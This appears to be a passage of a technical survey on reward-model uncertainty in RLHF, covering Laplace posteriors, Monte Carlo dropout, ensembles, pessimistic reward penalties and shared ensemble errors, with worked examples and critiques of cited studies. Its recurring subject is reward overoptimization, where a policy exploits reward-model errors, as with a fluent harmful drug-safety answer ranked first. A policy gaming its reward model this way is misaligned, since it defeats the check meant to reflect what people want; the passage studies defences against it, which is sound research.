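Best-of-n sampling depends on differences between scores for the same prompt. The posterior gives the uncertainty of such a difference as √((z − z′)ᵀH⁻¹(z − z′)). Suppose two answers claim that the drugs are safe together but differ in tone, with features (1, 1) and (0, 1). Each score has an uncertainty of about 1.0, but the uncertainty of the difference is only 0.1, because both answers contain the same untested claim. The reward model can reliably predict which answer people would find friendlier. If the second answer instead had the same tone as the first but didn't make the claim, the difference would be (0, 1) and its uncertainty would be 1.0. A dangerous claim therefore triggers a flag based on this uncertainty only when the claim affects the choice between answers.

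*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also uses score differences. It calculates the smallest change to the head's weights that would move a completion from above its group's average score to below it. It measures the size of this change the same way in every direction, whereas a Laplace posterior allows larger changes in directions that few comparisons constrain.

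Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use a formula that looks almost the same but treats shared features differently:

U(x, y) = b · √(zᵀM⁻¹z), with M = λI + Σ (z⁺z⁺ᵀ + z⁻z⁻ᵀ)

The matrix M adds up the features of every completion in the data rather than the differences within pairs. The multiplier b depends on the dataset and on how much confidence the developer wants. If the network is infinitely wide, the reward model's error is provably at most U plus a constant, with a chosen probability. Real networks only approximate infinite width, and the method drops the constant.

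The choice between H and M matters for safety. Suppose all 99 comparisons pair the features (1, 1) with (0, 1), so both answers always make the dangerous claim. H is still diag(100, 1), so a completion with features (0, 1) has an uncertainty of 1.0 under H. With λ = 1 and b = 1, M gives the same completion an uncertainty of 0.10, because text with this claim appears in the data 198 times. But no annotator compared an answer that makes the claim with one that doesn't, so the data contain no evidence on how much the claim should lower the score. U measures how familiar the text is, so it can be low even when the comparisons have not tested the text's harmful feature.

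The 2024 experiments show that familiarity tracks overoptimization. Zhang, Ton and colleagues used a gold reward model of 13 billion parameters and a proxy and policy of 7 billion each, and recorded completions every ten steps of reinforcement learning. On both a dialogue and a summarization dataset, U rose as the gap between proxy and gold reward widened. The disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models tracked the gap less closely, especially on summaries, and adding two more models did not help. But those reward models came from a smaller base model, so the comparison is partly between base models. Also, both U and the gap tend to grow during training, which would produce some correlation even if U couldn't separate good completions from bad ones at the same step.

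They also trained policies on human preferences and subtracted a penalty based on U. On summarization, judged by GPT-4 together with human labellers, these policies won 50 percent of comparisons against ordinary reinforcement learning and lost 30 percent. On dialogue, they won 33.5 percent and lost 27 percent. In 2026, *RewardUQ* tested a linear head based on differences, so its results don't apply directly to M.

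### Laplace-LoRA and best-of-n

In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) tested whether a Laplace posterior could reduce overoptimization. They reused the simulated setup of Coste and colleagues, in which a 7-billion-parameter reward model provides the gold reward. A 1.4-billion-parameter policy wrote two completions for each training prompt, and the gold model ranked each pair. They then used LoRA to train a 70-million-parameter proxy reward model on these rankings, and fitted the posterior to its LoRA weights.

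They sampled 12,500 completions for each of 1,000 new prompts, which allowed best-of-n with n up to that number. At the maximum n, the KL divergence is about 8.4 by the usual formula. They subtracted k times either the posterior standard deviation or the variance from each score, with k between 1 and 10.

Without a penalty, the gold reward began to fall at the largest values of n. Both penalties reduced this overoptimization, and they grew stronger as n increased, as expected if best-of-n picks stranger completions from larger samples. The two performed similarly, though the variance penalty was perhaps slightly better at small n. When the researchers raised k as far as 30, the standard deviation penalty reduced the gold reward more than the variance penalty did. Applying Laplace-LoRA to every member of an ensemble improved results further, which makes sense because the ensemble covers several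 minima and each posterior covers the neighbourhood of one. The researchers also report that their approach reached the highest gold reward in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty.

These results concern quality on ordinary instructions, not harm. In one example of extreme overoptimization, the policy was asked to name a company that gives back to its community and produced a long chain of phrases about ensuring integrity, compliance and quality. The proxy scored it 7.1 and the gold model −0.9. Almost nothing in the training data resembles such text, so any reasonable measure of unfamiliarity should catch it. A fluent answer recommending a dangerous combination of drugs would be a much harder test.

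### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training method that switches off a randomly chosen share p of a network's units at each step, so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one unit. Developers normally turn it off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and scores the completion K times, each with a different random mask (the set of units switched off). The mean of the K scores is the reward, and their standard deviation is the uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani, who proposed the method in 2016, interpreted it as approximate Bayesian inference, in which each mask produces a slightly different network and these networks approximate a sample from the posterior.

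A linear head makes it easy to compare this with the Laplace approximation. If dropout acts on the features and the remaining ones are scaled up to keep the average score unchanged, the variance of the score is

p/(1 − p) · Σ θ̂ᵢ² zᵢ²

The formula contains the trained weights and the features of the completion, but not H, so adding comparisons changes the variance only by changing the weights. The variance doesn't shrink as evidence accumulates, although an estimate of epistemic uncertainty should.

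In the drug example, suppose training has set the weight for tone to 2 and left the weight for drug claims at 0, because no comparison tests such claims and the prior pulls their weight to zero. With p = 0.1, dropout uncertainty is 0.67 for a completion with features (1, 0) and 0 for one with features (0, 1). Laplace gives 0.1 and 1.0. Dropout wrongly assigns the lower uncertainty to the completion with the drug claim, because switching off a feature with zero weight cannot change the score.

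This is also why dropout uncertainty may not grow with distance from the training data. It grows only when the completion has larger values of the features that the head already uses. An unusual completion can differ from the data in other ways, and most language models rescale their final features to a roughly constant size. Dropout in earlier layers is more complicated because a mask there can change which features the network produces, but the masks are still random and don't depend on what the training data cover.

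Yang and colleagues (2023) used ten dropout passes at a rate of 0.1 on Llama 2 7B. Calibration error fell only from 16.1 to 15.0 on familiar questions and from 34.2 to 33.5 on health questions. A three-member LoRA ensemble reached 13.3 and 31.0. Dropout worked much better on the small language model RoBERTa-base but less well on RoBERTa-large. *RewardUQ* (2026) reports more favourable results for dropout, but for a version that also trains the rest of the network.

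### Four methods on one benchmark

*RewardUQ* (February 2026) is the most systematic comparison so far of uncertainty estimates for reward models. It tests four methods on Qwen 3 language models.

| Method | Source of uncertainty | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of small heads | Spread of 20 two-layer heads on a fixed network | 32 billion |
| LoRA ensemble | Spread of 8 adapters, each with a linear head | 4 billion |
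| Monte Carlo dropout | Spread over 20 dropout masks | 4 billion |
| Bayesian linear head | √(zᵀH⁻¹z), on a fixed network | 32 billion |

The dropout method uses direct preference optimization to train a policy on the comparisons, without a separate reward head. Its reward for a completion is the log ratio of the completion's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the original policy. The method applies dropout masks just before the policy's output layer.

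*RewardUQ* trained each method on three datasets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons and tested it on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models. Each completion gets an interval, its score plus or minus a multiple of its uncertainty. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two completions don't overlap. The confident-true rate is the share of all comparisons that the reward model ranks confidently and correctly, and the confident-false rate is the share it ranks confidently but wrongly. The confident-false rate matters most for safety, because flagging uncertain predictions doesn't catch these errors.

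Comparing separate intervals does not account for errors that may cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. The answers with features (1, 1) and (0, 1) each have an uncertainty of about 1.0, so their intervals overlap unless their scores are far apart, but the uncertainty of the difference is only 0.1. Some predictions therefore count as unconfident even though the data determine them well. The intervals also use different multiples of the uncertainty, 2 for the small heads and dropout and 0.5 for the Bayesian head.

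To rank the methods, *RewardUQ* combines the two rates into one score. If T and F are the shares of correct and wrong predictions, and CT and CF the confident-true and confident-false rates, the score is

CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T)

This score is a questionable measure of uncertainty because it can be higher when a model's confidence is uninformative. Suppose a reward model ranks 80 percent of comparisons correctly. If half of its correct predictions and a quarter of its wrong ones are confident, its confidence is informative and its score is 0.34. If it assigns zero uncertainty to every prediction, all of them are confident and its score rises to 0.40. *RewardUQ* limits this problem by first excluding settings with poor calibration, but its measure of interval error penalizes only intervals that are too narrow. The ranking therefore reflects accuracy as well as how well the uncertainty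 estimates identify mistakes.

The Bayesian linear head had the highest score in most settings but scored lower than the ensemble of small heads on UltraFeedback, the smallest training dataset. The starting model mattered most for these two methods, which keep the network fixed. They did much better starting from Skywork-Reward-V2 models, already trained on about 26 million comparisons, than from generic Qwen 3 models. With generic models, they did worse than LoRA ensembles and dropout, which can adapt the features. This fits the linear example, where the uncertainty estimate can only be as good as the features. Most earlier studies started from generic models, so they may have underestimated the methods they tested.

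The ranking score improved less and less as models grew, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. The confident-false rate fell more slowly with model size than the confident-true rate rose. Smaller models mostly predicted probabilities near 50 percent and were slightly overconfident when their predictions were further from it. Calibration was similar across methods. The main exception was the ensemble of small heads on the generic 32-billion-parameter model, whose intervals were much less reliable.

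Safety is one of RewardBench's four categories, along with ordinary chat, difficult chat and reasoning. *RewardUQ* calculates its rates within each category and then averages them, but doesn't report safety separately. An average confident-false rate of 5 percent could mean 5 percent in every category, or 14 percent on safety and 2 percent in each of the others. The averages therefore don't show whether any of the four methods assigns high uncertainty to its mistakes about harmful completions.

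*RewardUQ* also did not test how well the resulting rewards and uncertainties guide later policy training. This choice was deliberate, to separate the quality of the estimates from the many other things that affect reinforcement learning. As a result, all the completions came from a fixed benchmark rather than from a policy that had learned to exploit the reward model's errors.

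## Penalties that lower the reward of uncertain completions

An uncertainty estimate affects a policy only when it is part of the training or selection objective. The usual method is pessimism, which means lowering a completion's reward when the estimate of that reward is uncertain. Best-of-n or reinforcement learning then favors a completion with a good, well-supported score over one with a slightly higher score based on little evidence. The size of the penalty depends on what the developer believes about the reward model's errors.

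### Four rules applied to three completions

Suppose K reward models score a completion, and their scores have mean r̄ and standard deviation u. Researchers combine the scores in four main ways, where c and λ are positive numbers that the developer chooses.

| Rule | Reward | What it assumes about the members |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | r̄ | Their errors mostly cancel |
| Worst-case | min r_k | At least one member does not score the completion too high |
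| Mean minus standard deviation | r̄ − c · u | The mean is rarely too high by more than c · u |
| Uncertainty-weighted | r̄ − λ · u² | The plausible rewards are roughly Gaussian, with a variance close to u² |

The mean rule is the only one that does not penalize uncertainty. If one of five members scores a completion five points too high, the mean rises by one point, and the policy can exploit that. Worst-case optimization avoids overestimating a completion as long as at least one member does not overestimate it, and it has no weight to tune. However, its penalty grows with the size of the ensemble. If the scores are Gaussian, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten is 1.54 below.

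The variance rule penalizes small disagreements less than the standard deviation rule does, and large ones more. With c and λ both at 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.2 lowers a completion's reward by 0.10 points under the standard deviation rule and 0.02 under the variance rule. A standard deviation of 3 lowers it by 1.5 and 4.5 points. If a developer doubles every score, the standard deviation doubles but the variance quadruples, so the developer has to halve λ to keep the same ranking.

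Here are three completions, each with scores from five members. C is harmful. The table uses c = 1 and λ = 0.5.

| Completion | Scores | Mean | Worst-case | Mean minus standard deviation | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| B | 3.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.38 |
| C | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 1.94 | 2.00 |

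The variance here is the mean squared deviation of the K scores, following Coste and colleagues. Dividing by K − 1 instead of K would lower B's last entry from 0.38 to 0.20.

The mean puts B ahead of A because one member gives B a score of 3.5, although the other four rate B well below A. All three pessimistic rules put A ahead of B, and any λ above 0.07 gives the same order. But every rule puts C first, and raising λ does not help because C's scores have the same spread as A's. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that disagreement cannot reveal an error that all members share.

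Worst-case optimization also requires the members' scores to have a common zero. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses an ensemble of policies trained by direct preference optimization, so each member's score is a log ratio of probabilities. Before taking the minimum, the method corrects each member's log ratio for the log ratios that member gives to other completions for the same prompt, using data outside the member's own share. This gives the members' scores a common zero for each prompt.

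### The 2023 result

Coste and colleagues published the first study of these rules for language models in 2023, and most later work on reward penalties cites it. They compared the mean, worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules using five 44-million-parameter reward models, once with clean labels and once with 25 percent of the labels flipped to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 completions, the ensembles reached a higher final gold reward than single reward models, by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and about 75 percent with noisy ones. The plain mean achieved much of this gain without pessimism, because averaging five models removes some of the error from the random seed and the noisy labels. Pessimism mattered most at large n, where, with noisy labels, the gold reward eventually fell under the mean rule but not under the other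 two. The percentages are hard to compare with those from other studies because a percentage gain in reward depends on where zero falls on the reward scale.

The reinforcement learning experiments used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves the policy in many small steps. Without a KL penalty, worst-case and uncertainty-weighted optimization reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without notably lowering the gold reward. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimization required a weight of 0.2, and the policy ended with a much lower gold reward.

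This is probably because a KL penalty also lowers the reward for useful departures from the starting policy, while a disagreement penalty lowers it only where the reward models disagree. The measured disagreement is consistent with this. With noisy labels, the variance between the reward models grew by only about 20 percent when the policy optimized the uncertainty-weighted reward with λ = 0.1, far less than when it optimized their mean reward. Most reasonable values of λ gave similar gold rewards.

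The pessimistic rules still helped when the reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, about as many as the policy. In 2024, Yang and colleagues also reduced overoptimization in best-of-n sampling by subtracting the standard deviation or variance of a Laplace posterior from each completion's reward.

A later test of the standard deviation rule was less encouraging. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, trained a linear head on the features of a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. The data were about 42,000 comparisons derived from the ratings of 1,500 people in 75 countries. Their method also estimates how reliably people with different backgrounds choose the completion with the higher reward, and the uncertainty about this widens the confidence interval around each score. They then returned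 the completion whose interval had the highest lower end:

r(x, y) − q · s(x, y)

where s is the standard error of the score and q is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval.

The experiment used 128 completions for each of 805 prompts, with a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. It compared four versions of best-of-n, each with and without pessimism, at five values of n. The pessimistic version had the higher gold reward in 17 of the 20 comparisons, but the differences were small, ranging from 0.7 to 2.2 percent for ordinary best-of-n.

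The penalty also failed to stop overoptimization in these results. From 40 to 128 candidates, the gold reward fell by about 50 both without pessimism (294.7 to 244.3) and with it (299.8 to 249.7), possibly because the interval relies on the reward being a linear function of the model's features. The interval covers the error from having a finite number of comparisons, but not the error from features that miss something important.

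### Deriving the size of the penalty

The weight λ is a free choice in all these experiments. Hahami and colleagues derive a value for it from distributionally robust optimization, a method for making decisions that remain good even if the beliefs behind them are somewhat wrong.

1. Replace the single score with a probability distribution p(r) over the completion's reward, with mean μ and variance σ². It can come from an ensemble or from a posterior.
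2. Imagine an adversary who may replace p with a less favorable distribution Q but has to pay β times the KL divergence between Q and p. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach: r̃ = min over Q of E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p).
3. Find the minimum. It is at Q*(r) ∝ p(r) · e^(−r/β), which moves probability from high rewards to low ones.
4. Put Q* back into the total. With Z = E_p[e^(−r/β)], the log ratio of Q* to p is −r/β − log Z. The two terms in r cancel, which leaves r̃ = −β · log E_p[e^(−r/β)].
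5. Suppose p is Gaussian. The expectation is then e^(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), so r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β).

The last line is uncertainty-weighted optimization with λ = 1/(2β), where β acts as a temperature. When β is very high, the adversary leaves the ensemble's distribution almost unchanged, and the effective reward approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest possible reward, which for an ensemble is the worst-case rule. The mean, worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules are special cases or approximations of one formula, and the choice between them depends on how wrong the ensemble's distribution is assumed to be.

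The formula in step 4 also shows where the Gaussian version goes wrong. At β = 1 (λ = 0.5), the Gaussian version gives B a reward of 0.38, while the exact formula gives 0.71. No weighted average of B's five scores could be as low as 0.38, because the lowest score is 0.4. The gap is much larger at β = 0.1, where the Gaussian version gives −6.1 and the exact formula gives 0.50.

The Gaussian version also doesn't distinguish an unusually low score from an unusually high one. A completion with scores of −1.3, 1.7, 1.8, 1.6 and 1.7 mirrors B's scores around their mean, so it has the same mean and variance and also gets 0.38. The exact formula gives it 0.13, compared with 0.71 for B, because its outlying score is low rather than high. If that score comes from the only member to have learned that two drugs are dangerous together, a developer would want it to count for more. Worst-case optimization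 counts only the lowest score, so it gives the completion −1.3.

Hahami and colleagues recommend the Gaussian version as the default for small ensembles, although they know it can be too pessimistic. With five members, the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71 percent, and finer details of the distribution are even harder to estimate. The exact formula tends to give too high a value when there are few members.

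The derived weight is also far from what researchers have used. For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues give the adversary the same β as the policy's KL penalty, though they note that the two need not be equal. With the KL weight of 0.01 from the 2023 experiments, λ would be 50, and a standard deviation of only 0.2 would lower a completion's reward by two points. Coste and colleagues used a λ 500 times smaller, 0.1, when they tracked disagreement during reinforcement learning. Hahami and colleagues, who justify their formula mathematically rather than experimentally, suggest that a freely chosen λ may compensate for badly calibrated variances. If so, developers still need to tune λ, because the derivation depends on accurate variances.

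They also derive an effective reward by a Bayesian route, which has the opposite effect. It treats "this completion is optimal" as an event with probability e^(r/β), after shifting the rewards so that the highest possible one is zero. Averaging this probability over the uncertain reward gives

r̃ = β · log E_p[e^(r/β)]

which for a Gaussian is μ + σ²/(2β). This route raises uncertain rewards, because the exponential gives more weight to the chance that the reward is very high than to the chance that it is very low. At β = 1, B would get 2.07 and overtake even C, at 2.00. Taking account of uncertainty therefore does not automatically make a policy cautious. The caution comes from the adversary, which is an extra assumption about how badly the reward model could fail.

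### Charging more for uncertain changes to the policy

Another option is to leave the reward unchanged and make the KL penalty depend on uncertainty. In the July 2024 talk *Towards Reliable Alignment*, Gopalan proposed that a language model should not move far in directions where the reward model isn't confident. Banerjee and colleagues developed the idea into a training method in 2025.

To build their ensemble, they first trained one reward model, based on the language model Gemma 2B, on about 50,000 comparisons from eight public datasets, including some about safety. They then froze the network, added nine heads next to the original one, and trained all ten for half a pass through the data. The shared network is a significant difference from the talk, which describes ten reward models trained completely independently.

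The ten heads disagreed in all four categories of RewardBench: chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. Banerjee and colleagues computed the variance of the ten scores for each preferred completion. In every category, the mean variance was above 4 and the median above 3, so a typical standard deviation was around 2 points. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a difference of 2 points changes a predicted preference from 50 to 88 percent. They also found substantial variance in the score difference between the preferred and the rejected completion, so constant offsets between the heads cannot fully explain the disagreement.

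Unfinished training may partly explain this. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and about 2,000 steps, the optimizer can move each weight by roughly 0.02 at most, which is about the size of a typical random starting weight.

The safety result also provides little evidence about harm, because the variances of single scores are for preferred completions, which in a safety test are mostly the appropriate ones. These variances show that the heads disagree about good answers to safety prompts, but not whether the heads disagree more about dangerous answers.

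Ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight 1 maximizes the average of r̄ − log(π/π₀), where π is a completion's probability under the policy and π₀ its probability under the starting policy. The variance-aware version maximizes the average of

r̄ − σ² · log(π/π₀)

where σ² is the variance of the ten scores. A change that costs 1 point for a completion with a variance of 1 costs 10 points for one with a variance of 10.

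Suppose a prompt has only two possible completions, each with a starting probability of 50 percent and the same mean reward. Ordinary training leaves the probabilities as they are. If the two variances are 12 and 3, the variance-aware objective is highest when the more uncertain completion has a probability of 26 percent. So although the method never lowers the reward of uncertain completions, it moves the policy away from them as well as slowing changes.

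Banerjee and colleagues state that the best policy multiplies each starting probability by e^(r̄/(βσ²)), where β sets the overall size of the penalty, and compare this to choosing investments by their ratio of return to risk. The formula cannot be exactly right, because adding the same constant to every reward changes its result whenever the variances differ, but does not change which policy maximizes the objective. Maximizing the objective directly gives the exponent (r̄ − m)/(βσ²) − 1, where m is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Adding a constant to every reward shifts m by the same amount, so the policy stays the same.

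They also proved that a closely related variance-aware method is never more likely than its ordinary counterpart to end with a policy worse than the starting one. The proof assumes that each score's error is Gaussian, averages zero and is independent of the errors on other completions, which excludes errors like the one on C. In 1,000 simulations with three options, the worst of which had a very uncertain reward estimate, the ordinary method did worse than choosing at random 39 percent of the time and the variance-aware method 0.15 percent of the time.

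In their main experiment, they trained 80 policies with each method, starting from the small language model GPT-2, and used an 8-billion-parameter reward model to represent the true reward. Twenty-nine percent of the ordinary policies scored below the starting policy, compared with 5 percent of the variance-aware ones. The average true reward was 0.31 for the ordinary policies and 0.34 for the variance-aware ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. The variance of the results was much lower for the variance-aware policies, at 0.012 compared with 0.076. This would help a developer who trains only one policy, because a bad result is less likely and a typical one is about as good.

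However, it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from knowing which completions are uncertain. The variances average more than 4, so the variance-aware method also has a KL penalty several times stronger overall. A stronger penalty alone keeps policies closer to the starting point and to one another. A comparison with a uniform KL penalty of the same average strength would settle this, but Banerjee and colleagues compare their method only with the ordinary version.

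The researchers repeated the experiment with Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 0.5B, using large language models as judges in place of the ensemble. Each judge gave an interval for a completion's aesthetic value, and the training reward was a random number from that interval. The risk of ending below the starting policy fell in all six combinations of policy and judge, from a range of 18 to 48 percent to a range of 6 to 41 percent. But the researchers defined the true reward as the midpoint of the same interval, so the errors were random and averaged zero by design. The method should work best under these conditions.

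### Caution in best-of-n

A penalty can also come from a single reward model and a second network that measures how unusual a completion is. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, adapted this penalty from curiosity, a technique that rewards a learning agent for visiting situations it cannot yet predict. Their method, caution, subtracts the prediction error from the reward instead of adding it.

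They take the features that the reward model computes at one of its inner layers and train a small predictor network to reproduce them. The training data are completions that the policy itself wrote to ordinary prompts, so the method needs no human labels. The predictor learns to reproduce the features of typical completions and does worse on unusual ones. Best-of-n then returns the completion with the highest value of

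r(x, y) − λ · ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²

where T stands for the reward model's features and P for the predictor's attempt to reproduce them.

They tested caution with a policy of 3 billion parameters on three sets of reasoning problems, where every answer is either right or wrong. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BIG-Bench Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. These are the percentages of correct answers when best-of-n chose from 512 completions:

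| Test | Reward only | Reward with penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

With the reward alone, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3 percent, then fell as the number of completions grew. This is overoptimization measured against correct answers instead of a gold reward. The penalty removed most of the fall. On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model and returning the most typical completion worked best. The reward model's scores did more harm than good there, and the penalty helped mainly by overriding them.

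Accuracy depended heavily on which features the predictor learned to reproduce. When Yu and colleagues trained it to reproduce the features of a random network, as in a version of curiosity called random network distillation, accuracy on GSM8K was at most 74.9 percent with 512 completions. Predictors with the reward model's full architecture had about half the prediction error of smaller ones but gave slightly lower accuracy, apparently because they could reproduce the features of unusual completions too.

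In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution to a word problem at or near the top of 1,000 completions, and the penalty moved it almost to the bottom. The solution also ignored the answer format the prompt asked for. A policy usually follows such an instruction, so a completion that ignores it is unusual whether or not its answer is right. The penalty may have responded to the unusual format rather than to the wrong answer.

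Yu and colleagues expect their results to carry over to safety, but they tested only reasoning. One reason for doubt is that the penalty is low for completions that resemble what the policy usually writes. If the policy often recommends a dangerous drug combination in a friendly, well-organized paragraph, the predictor will have been trained on many such paragraphs, and the penalty will be small. It could therefore catch harmful completions that are unusual for the policy, but not ones the policy often produces.

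### Smaller updates from uncertain scores

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, calls for a different kind of correction because it never uses the reward directly. It samples several completions for a prompt and calculates an advantage for each one:

A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, so one inaccurate score can change every completion's advantage. Training makes completions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, give an example with four answers to a request for a brief tip. A long answer full of buzzwords gets a score of 20 and a good short answer gets 8. The high score lifts the group's mean to 9, so the long answer has an advantage of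 1.66 and the good one has −0.15, and training would make the good answer less likely.

Their reward model estimates a range for the reward instead of a single number. It predicts several quantiles of the label that a completion would receive, and the median serves as the score. The researchers then use labelled examples that they held back from training to set the width of the range, so that at least 90 percent of new labels fall inside it if the new examples resemble the old ones. This procedure, conformal calibration, does not assume that the errors are Gaussian. The next step does, because it converts the width of each range into a noise variance n_i². The method subtracts the average noise variance from the variance of the group's rewards to estimate the real differences in quality, s², and calculates a new advantage:

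Ã_i = s² / (s² + n_i²) · (r_i − μ) / s

If s is 2, a completion with a noise level of 0.5 keeps 94 percent of its advantage, and one with a noise level of 6 keeps 10 percent, so the uncertain high score in the example would have little influence on the policy.

The correction moves every uncertain advantage toward zero, whether positive or negative, so it is not strictly pessimistic. If the reward model gives a harmful completion a low but uncertain score, training discourages that completion less than ordinary GRPO would, whereas a pessimistic penalty would discourage it more.

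Unlike ensemble disagreement, the range reflects how labels vary for similar completions, so it includes aleatoric uncertainty and stays wide where annotators disagree. This could be an advantage for completions like the mental health replies that divided the psychiatrists. But the 90 percent guarantee holds only for completions like those in the held-back examples, and reinforcement learning moves the policy away from such completions.

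Pan and colleagues write in their abstract that the method reduces reward hacking, but their experiments test only the reward model, and they leave reinforcement learning to future work. On three datasets, they selected the half of the test examples with the narrowest ranges and measured how well the reward model predicted their labels. One dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, has labels for the severity of a completion's harm. The predictions explained 98.5 percent of the variation in severity within the confident half. A standard model explained 85.0 percent on a random half, while an ensemble explained 88.1 percent and Monte Carlo dropout 86.3 percent on the halves that those methods were most confident about.

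Together with the reported squared errors, these figures imply that severity has a variance of about 0.9 in the confident half and about 1.15 in a random half. If the confident half were almost entirely harmless completions, its variance would be close to zero. The reward model is evidently confident about many severe completions as well as many harmless ones. It predicts their severity accurately, but a narrow range does not indicate that a completion is safe.

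## Errors that all ensemble members share

In the earlier example, all five reward models overrated the harmful completion C by about the same amount, so no penalty based on disagreement could keep it from ranking first. The value of an ensemble therefore depends on how much of its members' error is shared.

### Shared and individual error

Member k's score for a completion is the true reward plus two errors:

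r_k(x, y) = r*(x, y) + s(x, y) + e_k(x, y)

Here r* is the true reward, s is the shared error, which has the same value for all K members, and e_k is the individual error of member k. Assume that the errors average zero and are independent of each other. Taking the mean of the scores leaves the shared error unchanged, while the individual errors partly cancel:

Var(error of the mean) = Var(s) + Var(e)/K

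Disagreement measures how far the scores lie from their mean. Every score contains the same true reward and the same shared error, so subtracting the mean removes both. The expected variance between the members is therefore Var(e), where e is each member's individual error.

Suppose each member's error has a variance of 1 and any two members' errors have a correlation of 0.8. Then Var(s) is 0.8 and Var(e) is 0.2. Averaging five members reduces the error variance from 1 to 0.84, averaging ten reduces it to 0.82, and no number of members reduces it below 0.8. The expected disagreement is 0.2, so a developer who assumed independent errors would calculate a standard error of √(0.2/5) = 0.2 for the mean, but the correct value is √0.84, or about 0.92.

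These are the results for five members at other correlations:

| Correlation between members' errors | Variance of the mean's error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

If several ensembles have equally accurate members, the one whose members disagree least has the least accurate mean. Afrin and Shihab, who derive these formulas, divide by K instead of K − 1 to calculate disagreement, so the example gives 0.16 instead of 0.2. Under their definition, disagreement and the variance of the mean's error always add up to the error variance of a single member.

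Their proof that disagreement cannot reveal a shared error also applies to any other formula based only on the members' scores. C's five scores, which average 2.0, would be the same whether its true reward were 2.0 with no shared error or −3.0 with a shared error of 5. Distinguishing these cases requires information from outside the ensemble, such as an expert's label.

### Errors that change which completion wins

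Some shared errors are harmless. If every member gives three extra points to all completions for a medical question, best-of-n still returns the same completion, and the best policy under a KL penalty also stays the same. The error would matter only to a developer who blocks completions below a fixed score. But if the members give the three points only to completions that sound certain, those completions start to win. Afrin and Shihab therefore separate errors that are constant within a prompt from errors that vary by response. (Constants that differ between members cause a separate problem, since they inflate disagreement.)

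For best-of-n they prove a limit on how much the ensemble's mean overrates the returned completion. If the errors have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, the expected overestimate is at most

b + √(2v · log n)

where b is the average constant for the prompt and v is the variance of the mean's response-dependent error. With b = 0 and n = 1,000, the limit is 3.7 points for one reward model with an error variance of 1. Five members with independent errors lower it to 1.7, but five with a correlation of 0.8 lower it only to 3.4. The constant b drops out of a second bound, on how much worse the returned completion is than the best one in the sample.

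Measuring the shared error is difficult because researchers rarely know the true reward. They usually subtract a stronger model's score from each member's score instead, but any error in the stronger model's score then appears in all K differences and looks like an error the members share. Afrin and Shihab show that two reference scores with independent errors would solve this. But independent references are hard to find. The two they tried, from different model families, had a rank correlation of 0.42 on grade-school math and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Because the two tended to disagree about which completions were better on open-ended prompts, neither is a safe substitute for the true reward there.

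Math problems avoid this difficulty because their answers are known. In one test, five evaluators chose among 32 solutions to each of 120 problems, all written by a language model with 360 million parameters. About 37 percent of the problems had at least one correct solution among the 32. Choosing by the mean score found a correct solution for 10.0 percent of the problems. Choosing by the lowest score or by an uncertainty-penalized score found one for 10.8 percent, which is one more problem. No rule did significantly better than the mean. The ensemble beat a single evaluator by an average of 2.8 percentage points. These small gains are consistent with a large shared error, but the test of the rules is weak because the generator solves only 3 percent of problems per attempt.

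### Twenty-five reward models per task

In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues ran the most thorough study of shared errors in reward models. They fine-tuned each of five pretrained networks with five seeds, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing factually consistent news summaries. The models had 220 million, 770 million or 3 billion parameters.

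The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. The largest ones ranked 71.4 percent of the Reddit summary pairs correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more under optimization. When two of these models each chose the best of 16 summaries, they picked the same one 57 percent of the time if they had the same pretraining and 40 percent if they did not, compared with 6 percent by chance.

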